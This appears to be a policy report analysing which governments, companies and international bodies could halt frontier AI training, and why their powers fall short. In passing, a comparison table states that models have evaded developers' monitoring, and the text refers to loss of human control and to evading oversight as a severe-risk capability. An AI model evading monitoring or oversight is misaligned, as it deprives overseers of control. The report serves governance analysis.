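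The Accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. The audit reports go to the company's own directors, and Görgen objects that no public authority receives them or can impose sanctions. None of the four layers calls for a company to stop training if an auditor finds that its controls have failed.

The accord may still improve knowledge of what each project is doing, the second condition, at least inside each company. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will "aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027. The accord's text, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*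 (2026), also allows that it may one day make sense to turn these steps into law.

Congress has drafts that would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three, all of which would let the federal government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, would place government evaluators inside the companies. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or how much it puts into building new models, which is why Hashim and colleagues credit only this bill with directly addressing the pace of development. The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take 18 months to come into effect.

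None of these bills is law, and the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) finds no consensus on what a final bill would contain. The Democrats take over Congress in January with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Trump might not veto a bill that the companies support, but for now his power to block rules protects the default, which is continued development.

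### The states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Illinois's law also requires audits. None of the three laws requires developers to get the state's approval before training or releasing a model.

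Legislators in two of these states tried to go further. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025 as part of the RAISE Act, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed it.

Federal politicians can also weaken state regulation. In February, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state transparency bill, and the bill died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In September, U.S. Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would both block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The three newer bills would leave stronger state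 laws in place.

### Brussels and Beijing

The European Commission has been able to stop sales of general-purpose models in the EU since 2 August 2026, when its powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on them took effect. It can demand documents and test a model through the developer's interface or with access to the source code. If a test raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. The Commission can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

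A developer that refuses a European Commission order to take a model off the market faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. That is enough to make most companies either comply or leave the European market, and the Commission has no further power over a foreign company that leaves. The Commission does not appear to have ordered any frontier model off the market so far.

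The Commission should learn of many large projects early. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will exceed that threshold. Kimi K2.5 used little more than half that amount, by Epoch AI's estimate. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its capabilities, but would first have to notice it. The Act also exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so even Mistral, in Paris, needs no permission to start a training run.

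China does require permission for some generative AI services offered to the public. Under interim rules in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. The 2024 technical standard that guides these assessments specifies a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.

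Regulators have used this power to delay releases. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the public until the end of August. The authorities can also block foreign services that break the rules.

But the standard concentrates on what a model says, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", so a model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities could still pass. The interim rules also exempt companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they don't cover training, internal use or services sold only abroad. The Chinese government could surely use its general power over Chinese companies to stop a domestic training run, but foreign governments could neither trigger that nor count on it.

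### Why the powers do not add up

The table scores each holder against the five conditions for a full veto.

| Holder | Coverage | Knowledge | Rule for deciding | Enforcement | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer, over its own models | No: one company | Mostly, though models have evaded monitoring | Yes: management or board decides | Yes | No: it can resume when it likes |
| US federal government | No: US developers, so far at release | Partly: early access is mostly voluntary | Partly: Commerce can act alone, without published criteria | Partly: fast, but open to legal challenge | No: officials lifted the order after 18 days |
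| White House Accord | No: six US companies | Partly: reports stay inside each company | No | No | No: voluntary |
| California, Illinois and New York | No: large developers under state law | Partly: disclosures and audits | No: no approval needed | Partly: penalties, but no power to block | Partly: Congress could override them |
| European Commission | No: models on the EU market | Partly: strongest for models it has been told about | Yes: the Commission decides | Partly: fines and removal from the EU market | Mostly: set out in EU legislation |
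| China's regulators | No: public services in China | Partly: they test mainly for content | Yes: approval before launch | Yes, within China | Mostly: backed by the state |

No single holder of these powers has authority over every leading developer. Together they have some authority over all of them, but most of these powers apply to releases and sales. If Washington, Brussels and Beijing all used their powers on the same day, they could keep a new model from most of its customers, but its developer could still train the next one and use it internally. Only the developers have shown that they can stop training, and each can stop it only for its own models.

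Those who hold these powers also act separately. The Commission cannot ask Commerce to send a letter, and OpenAI's committee cannot convene Google's board. If every developer received the same warning, the most optimistic one could still carry on, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than humans), made a similar argument in Persuasion in June. He wrote that even if one scientist worked out how to control such an AI, nobody could stop a different company or country from rushing ahead unless governments intervened.

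The gaps would be clearest with an open-weight model from China. Suppose Moonshot trained a model as capable as Fable 5 and published the weights on a foreign website. Commerce could not make Moonshot switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The Commission could order Moonshot to withdraw it from the EU, but people who had downloaded it would keep their copies. China's regulators could refuse to let Moonshot run a public chatbot on it, but that would not recall the weights either. Only Moonshot or the Chinese government could have prevented the release.

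## What power do international bodies and agreements have over frontier AI?

The UN Security Council is the one international body that could, in principle, order both the United States and China to stop their AI developers, because it can issue orders that bind every UN member. But either country can veto such an order. Other international arrangements, such as scientific panels and summit declarations, have broader support but much less power.

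### How the Security Council could order a halt

The UN Security Council has 15 members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its strongest powers come from Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Under Article 39, the Council decides whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of force, such as trade bans (Article 41), or authorise military action (Article 42). Article 25 obliges every UN member to carry out the Council's decisions.

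To halt frontier training, the Security Council would first have to find, under Article 39 of the UN Charter, that such training threatens the peace. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and members have stretched the phrase before, as in 2014, when the Council applied it to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. *Aware but Unwired*, from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, argues that the implications of AI for Article 39 have not been fully worked out. That is probably a minor obstacle, because the Council judges for itself what counts as a threat.

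The next step would be for the UN Security Council to tell every state what to forbid. Most Council decisions concern a particular country or conflict, but two well-known resolutions placed duties on all states. Resolution 1373, which the Council passed 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, obliges states to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. Resolution 1540, from 2004, obliges them to stop non-state groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Both passed unanimously, and each created a committee to monitor compliance.

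An AI resolution could follow the same pattern. It would require every state to ban anyone under its jurisdiction from training above some threshold, and a committee would collect reports on compliance. The Council's orders bind states, so the US government would have to enforce the ban on Anthropic and the Chinese government on Alibaba.

The precedents are weaker than they look, though. Both resolutions target groups that no permanent member wanted to protect, and 1540 did not restrict the permanent members' own nuclear arsenals. A halt to frontier training, by contrast, would hurt some of the most valuable companies in the United States and China. Compliance with 1540 was also incomplete. The Council asked for first reports within six months, but two years later about 60 states had still not sent one.

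### Why one vote is enough to stop it

A Security Council order needs nine votes, and any permanent member can block it by voting against it, though not by abstaining. The United States could therefore block a halt to training runs even if the other fourteen members voted for it.

A permanent member can also break an order it once voted for, then veto any resolution to punish it. This matters for frontier AI because the leading developers all have their headquarters in countries with permanent seats: the United States, China and, in Mistral's case, France.

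The Council could more easily act against a state without a permanent seat. If such a state began a frontier project that alarmed all five permanent members, they could forbid the project and impose sanctions. They did this to North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006. North Korea kept its weapons, so even a united Council may fail to stop a project.

If the Security Council imposed an open-ended halt on frontier AI development, each permanent member would gain a veto over resuming it, because lifting the halt would take a new resolution that any of them could block. Britain and the United States had this power over the sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s, which France and Russia wanted to relax. A government that hoped to resume training would probably insist on an expiry date so that its rivals couldn't prolong the halt indefinitely.

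### The Council's session of September 2026

France, which held the UN Security Council's presidency in September 2026, convened a briefing on AI and international security on 23 September. Britain had held the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The 2026 briefing was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

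The four outsiders who spoke were Altman, Amodei, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face. Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and for a fast system for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to verify what frontier models can do. These requests fall well short of an order to stop training.

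The permanent members disagreed even about this. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress was "not a reason to pause its further development", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He added that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide on its own controls and any talks to proceed by consensus among governments, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. France called for common rules within the UN, while Britain stressed safety, company transparency and preparation for accidents.

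China's position is less clear. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He also accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological edge, and he promoted open-source AI. China might well support UN rules on incidents but veto a halt that preserved the American lead or stopped Chinese companies from publishing model weights.

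Amodei's proposed ban on AI-designed biological weapons probably has the best chance of becoming a Security Council order. Resolution 1540 already obliges states to keep such weapons from non-state groups, whatever tools those groups use, so the ban would add little to states' existing obligations. However, it would restrict only a use of AI, so developers could continue training models.

Anything more ambitious looks unlikely. *Aware but Unwired* argues that creating a new Security Council body for AI would need more consensus than the permanent members have. Agreement is difficult even on old subjects. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), the members were due to adopt a statement on terrorism on 11 September after talks that were reportedly tense, partly because of new language on technology.

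The Center on International Cooperation argues that governments help to build customary international law, which binds states without a treaty, when they repeat a phrase such as "meaningful human control" in Council debates and UN resolutions. This slower route to influence could eventually make some positions harder to defend. But custom takes years to form, and a state that objects openly and consistently while a rule is forming can remain exempt from it. The United States is already objecting to global limits on AI.

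### The General Assembly can advise

Each of the 193 members of the UN General Assembly has one vote and none has a veto, but the Assembly's resolutions on matters such as AI are only recommendations. Since 1950, a procedure called Uniting for Peace has allowed the Assembly to take up a threat to the peace when a veto deadlocks the Security Council, but this too can only produce a recommendation. Even a 192-to-one vote for a halt would not legally require any developer to stop.

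In August 2025 the Assembly created two bodies for AI. One, the Independent International Scientific Panel, has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. Their task is to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, and to produce a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The Panel can explain why a kind of model is dangerous, but it cannot inspect a laboratory, demand a company's test results or order a government to forbid that model. Despite this limited mandate, the United States voted against the Panel's members when the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to two in February 2026.

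The Panel has so far been most useful as a source of shared facts. In September it published a brief on the risks of losing human control of AI, which described the July attack on Hugging Face. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, encouraged experts from frontier laboratories to engage with the Panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The Panel has to rely on such encouragement, so a developer with something to hide can decline to engage.

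The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and others share experience. It first met in Geneva in July 2026. Its co-chairs summarise the discussion, but the participants do not negotiate binding commitments. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in a debate on AI, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. Many of these countries will live with frontier models that they have no power to stop. The Dialogue has some value for them because they can be heard there, but it gives them no vote on what companies build.

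### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits began outside the UN, at Bletchley Park in Britain, in November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed *The Bletchley Declaration* (UK government, 2023) there. It affirms that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, and encourages them to be open about their plans for managing dangerous capabilities. The signatories did not promise to restrict any model.

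On the second day, a smaller group of governments from the G7, the EU, Australia, South Korea and Singapore agreed with leading companies to test new models before and after release. The hosts did not invite China to these talks, according to Prothom Alo's *UN chief leads calls for ‘united’ response to AI threats*. The participants acknowledged that developers and governments share responsibility for safety, but gave no government the power to stop a model that failed a test.

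The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closest to agreeing on when development should stop. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, including the point at which a model's capabilities would pose "severe risks" without protections. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists examples of such capabilities, including helping someone acquire chemical weapons and evading human oversight. China attended the summit but did not sign the agreement.

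Sixteen companies made a separate set of promises in Seoul. Each agreed to set its own limits on severe risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those limits. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Zhipu AI, the Chinese company now known as Z.ai. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not sign.

The Seoul commitments cover more of the leading developers than any other agreement. On their face, they require companies to stop development if they cross a threshold, but each company chooses its own threshold, judges whether it has crossed it, and can revise it later. When Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, no Seoul signatory had a procedure for objecting. The companies also promised to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, and several did not.

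Ministers had planned to discuss proposals for the shared thresholds at that summit, which France hosted in February 2025, but the summit produced no thresholds. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain, which had started the series with a summit on frontier risks, said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security.

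A year later in New Delhi, the United States and China both joined again. According to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026), 88 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration. Its seven themes include skills, energy efficiency and the use of AI in science. For safety, it relies largely on "industry-led voluntary measures" and a voluntary, non-binding collection of shared tools and benchmarks.

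The number of signatories roughly tripled between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, as the focus moved away from frontier risk. Barrett's model of treaties would predict something similar, since a large coalition is easiest to hold together when it requires little of its members. A government that breaks a summit promise faces criticism at most.

### A treaty that leaves out most development

Unlike the summit declarations, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Countries outside Europe can also join the convention, and the first signatories in September 2024 included the EU, Britain, Israel and the United States. China has not signed.

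A state must ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, not just sign it, before it is bound to carry it out. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council members. At the end of 2025, more than a year after the first signatures, fewer than five had ratified. The United States signed under President Biden, but the Trump administration is unlikely to pursue ratification because it is hostile to global governance.

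Even a country that ratifies the convention would not have to control most frontier training. The convention generally excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. Parties can apply its rules directly to private companies or choose other measures to meet its aims.

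One clause requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium, a ban or other measures for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. But each party makes that judgement for itself, and the clause covers uses of AI rather than its development. Parties report to a conference of all members, which can discuss a failure to comply and make recommendations but cannot fine a government or close a data centre.

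### The network of testers

Government testing institutes could give a coalition part of the knowledge it needs. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), ten countries and the EU affirmed the importance of cooperating on the science of AI safety. This led to a network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November. Its members included the United States, Britain, France, Japan and Kenya, but not China. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

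The institutes compare methods and run joint tests. This work may be more useful than a summit, because governments that measure models differently would struggle to agree that one had crossed a risk threshold. But the network itself has no legal power to obtain a model. Each institute depends on national law or a developer's cooperation for access, and none can block a release merely because the model did badly on another member's test.

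### Two calls for limits

In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never be allowed to do, with strong enforcement. The organisers included CeSIA, a French AI safety group. With less than a month left, governments have not done so. The signatories were mostly private individuals, who could propose a deadline but had no power to negotiate an agreement between governments.

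A year later, some governments issued their own call. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of Finland, 2026). The 22 original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, with two from Finland. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa, but none represented a permanent member of the Security Council. By late November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

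The Call asks companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Most ambitiously, it asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

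The Call would have the institution "convene" governments. If the institution existed and found that Anthropic's new model had crossed a threshold, it would call a meeting, and training could continue while the governments talked. To stop the run, they would still need a rule for deciding and a way to enforce the decision. The Call is not binding, and according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), it does not specify the thresholds either.

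It is still a more useful starting point than the New Delhi declaration, because it focuses on frontier models and connects verification to a point at which governments must respond. Its weakness is that the countries that signed at the launch have jurisdiction over few of the leading developers, so their agreement alone could not stop most frontier projects.

### The Paris Call and its off switch

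Some of those developers joined the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which came out of a meeting President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral all signed. Published counts of the signatories differ. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies, while *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, so more had evidently joined.

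US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Two of the leading American developers made promises in Paris that their government did not make.

The Paris Call's most striking promise is a commitment by developers to "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", explicitly including training and internal use. Most of the powers governments hold today begin only at release, so this promise applies earlier than they do.

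But a developer promises only to have the switch. The Call does not name anyone who can order a developer to use it, or any event that would require it to. OpenAI had stopped its own training twice before it signed, so the commitment may add little for OpenAI. The words "within their control" also exclude copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. A working switch would still help if governments later gained the right to order a halt, since they could hardly enforce one on a system its developer could not stop.

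The signatories also promise "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards that competent national authorities have established or recognised. This could reinforce a demanding national standard, but it requires nothing where the authority has set no standard. The signatories recognise the value of better incident reporting, but agree only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

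According to Stanciuc, CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc also notes that it sets no shared risk limits. The complaint seems right. Ministers had agreed in Seoul two and a half years earlier to develop such limits, and without them each developer still decides how much risk is too much. Macron has suggested making market access conditional on agreement with the Call's principles, which would at least give companies a reason to sign.

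### Bridgetown asks for talks

Two weeks after the Paris meeting, Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted an AI safety summit in Bridgetown. They called on UN members to start discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that Guterres wants the framework in place by next year, with independent oversight.

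The framework would bring together safety tests, common standards and cross-border reports of serious incidents, but it would not be a treaty. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described it before the summit as a structure that countries could use to build their own national safety systems. Guterres also wants compatible national approaches and has not asked for a single set of world rules. These limits may make the framework easier to accept, but they would also leave each government to decide for itself whether to stop a model.

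The hosts issued a political appeal, but it was still unclear who would formally support it. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from the US or Chinese government. Guterres, the appeal's main sponsor, leaves office at the end of December.

Mottley's more concrete demand is that buyers such as Barbados get an emergency switch for the AI they purchase, written into the terms of sale. This would be a partial veto, covering one country's use of a model, and the developer could still train the model and sell it elsewhere. The switch also might not help a small state worried about an agent attacking its banks, because the agent may belong to somebody else.

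### How the arrangements measure up

The table assesses the Security Council as if it had passed an order. It assesses the other arrangements as they stand.

| Body or agreement | Coverage | Knowledge | Rule for deciding | Enforcement | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council order | Yes: all UN members | No: it has no AI inspectors | Yes: nine votes and no permanent member against | Partly: sanctions or force, but permanent members can protect themselves | Potentially strong: an open-ended order lasts until the Council lifts it |
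| UN Panel and Dialogue | Partly: global, but non-military and without authority over developers | Partly: existing research and voluntary help | No | No | Partly: they depend on the Assembly's support |
| Summit declarations | Partly: many states, but a different group each time | No | No | No | No: the agenda changes with the host |
| Seoul company promises | Partly: most leading US developers, few Chinese ones | Partly: companies publish their own frameworks | Partly: each company decides for itself | No | No: companies can revise their limits |
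| Council of Europe convention | No: China is outside, and most research is exempt | Partly: parties report to one another | No: it has no procedure for a halt | No: it relies on national measures | Mostly: a treaty, though parties can withdraw |
| Network of testing institutes | No: China is outside | Partly: joint tests, where members have access | No | No | Partly: it depends on national funding |
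| Call for Control | No: neither the US nor China signed at launch | Not yet: it proposes verification | No: it proposes a meeting | No | No: the institution does not exist |
| Paris Call | No: the US, China, Google and Meta stayed out | Partly: disclosure and outside evaluation | No: each developer controls its own switch | No | No: voluntary |
| Bridgetown appeal | No: no known US or Chinese commitment | Not yet: it proposes tests and incident reports | No | No | No: talks have yet to begin |

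## Why have the United States and China not agreed to limits?

The United States and China could together stop most frontier development without a UN vote, because every leading developer except Mistral answers to one of their governments. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. They did not agree to limit development, but they did agree to hold regular talks, to warn each other about incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions.

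### Three summits

The first meeting, in Beijing in May, ended without a signed agreement on AI, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). But the two governments set up a Board of Trade to bargain over "non-sensitive goods", a phrase that the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* takes to mean that AI, advanced chips and export controls stay "outside the room". A Chinese academic commentary, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), was more hopeful and credited the meeting with making the discussion of AI more pragmatic.

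The talks became more specific in September. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, and the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) had only one sentence on the subject. Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. It did not define an incident, as Stan points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

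In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This exchange could be the most useful part of the dialogue, because China is outside the network of government testing institutes.

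The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, and did not mention limits on military systems.

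It is unclear whether this understanding requires a human to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its adversaries. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. The understanding resembles one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more operations, but both apply only to the use of AI, not its development.

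Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would begin.

The leaders may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Trump says Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), so there is no result to report as of 4 December. The G20 itself is unlikely to adopt limits, because the United States, as host, has asked it not to govern AI. US officials had already cut back the agenda by July, when sources described the summit to Patrick as a backdrop for a Trump–Xi meeting (*G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, 2026).

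### What China could do about a run in January

The 2026 agreements set no limit on training, provide for no inspections and give neither government a right to object to the other's projects. If Chinese officials concluded that Anthropic's postponed training run, due to start in January, was too dangerous, their only agreed options would be to raise it at the next dialogue or to try the incident channel, although no incident would have happened yet. The United States would have the same options if it objected to a run at Alibaba.

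The two countries' main advantage is coverage, since a joint limit would bind nearly every leading developer. Their current arrangements do poorly on the other four conditions for a veto. Each government learns only what the other chooses to disclose. They have no rule for deciding whether to call a halt, and they have not agreed to enforce a halt. The dialogue may also not last, because either leader can drop it. An earlier AI dialogue, begun under Biden, met once, in Geneva in May 2024.

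### Washington's reasons

The Trump administration's main argument is that the United States must not come second. "We must stay ahead," Bessent told CNBC. He called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence was for US laboratories to remain at the frontier. Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins" (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). If they are right, even an equal limit on both countries would be risky, because the United States could lose the lead it relies on for defence if China cheated.

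The administration also objects to an international body setting the limits. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed the September dialogue but rejected "a globalist scheme of control", according to Stan. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation". These statements rule out a strong international agency more clearly than they rule out a bargain with Beijing, since Trump described the guardrails as something "the two of us" would do.

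The industry's economic value is another obstacle. After Shenzhen, Trump said he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". A long halt to frontier training would probably do that, since investors have paid for data centres expecting better models. Trump has also said he will not let US companies build data centres abroad. He wants the investment at home, but the policy would also bring more of the world's frontier compute under US jurisdiction, where a later president could more easily order a halt.

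It is still a little surprising that the United States is so reluctant, since a freeze would preserve its lead. Trump, who called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", may think the danger is small. If so, inspecting Chinese projects would not change his mind. He may instead expect China to cheat, in which case inspections could make a real difference. His public statements fit both explanations.

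Trump has at least changed his tone. In September the two governments held AI talks while he was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). By late November he was saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

### Beijing's reasons

China is much more supportive of international AI governance than the United States is, but it wants governance to widen access to the technology as well as make it safe. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi launched in October 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control and supports talks at the UN about a new institution. It also declares that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups that hold others back.

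In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with its headquarters provisionally in Shanghai. He presented it as a way to coordinate rules and to help developing countries benefit from AI. The proposal did not include a power to license or halt training. Under this proposal, poorer states would probably gain better access to AI but would still have no say over a frontier training run in Hangzhou or San Francisco.

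A slowdown is less attractive to China because a freeze would keep it behind. China's Global Times attacked Amodei's plan, but officials have been more diplomatic. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said after the September summit that fairness between the two countries meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Chinese state-media supplement in the Los Angeles Times. He was describing the whole relationship, but a freeze that locked in an American lead would be hard to reconcile with that principle. At the White House, Xi described competition as a race in which each side tries to catch up with the other, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*.

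American chip controls add to the suspicion. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia processor that Chinese buyers can get under licence, and the US Commerce Department has also restricted their ability to rent better ones through data centres abroad. Trump said in November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none. When Americans propose restraint for the sake of safety, Chinese officials can easily see it as another way of holding China back.

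China has responded partly by trying to do without American chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while they built up their own supply, though he thought they were probably many years behind. China has also used its control over the supply of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and magnets. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on them. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, it suspended many of the controls for a year. If China eventually makes enough advanced chips for frontier training, the United States will lose its best means of stopping a Chinese project from outside.

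Inspections would also be difficult. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) write in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for the London policy institute Chatham House, that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. They cite no Chinese official for this. The claim seems too strong about weights, since several leading Chinese developers publish theirs. Training is more sensitive, because an inspector might learn how Chinese developers get so much from limited compute, or find chips the developers were not supposed to have. But China admits international inspectors to chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it may be willing to negotiate the terms of AI inspections.

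### Preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think better summits will not overcome this deadlock. They argue that binding limits on frontier AI are nearly impossible at present, and that governments should prepare to agree on them quickly after a disaster.

In their account, the United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and each country believes that winning the AI race could bring an advantage the other could never match. Other governments mostly want access to the technology, so they are reluctant to regulate it strictly. International institutions cannot enforce rules on powerful states, and because the UN seeks consensus, it tends to agree only to what its least willing member will accept.

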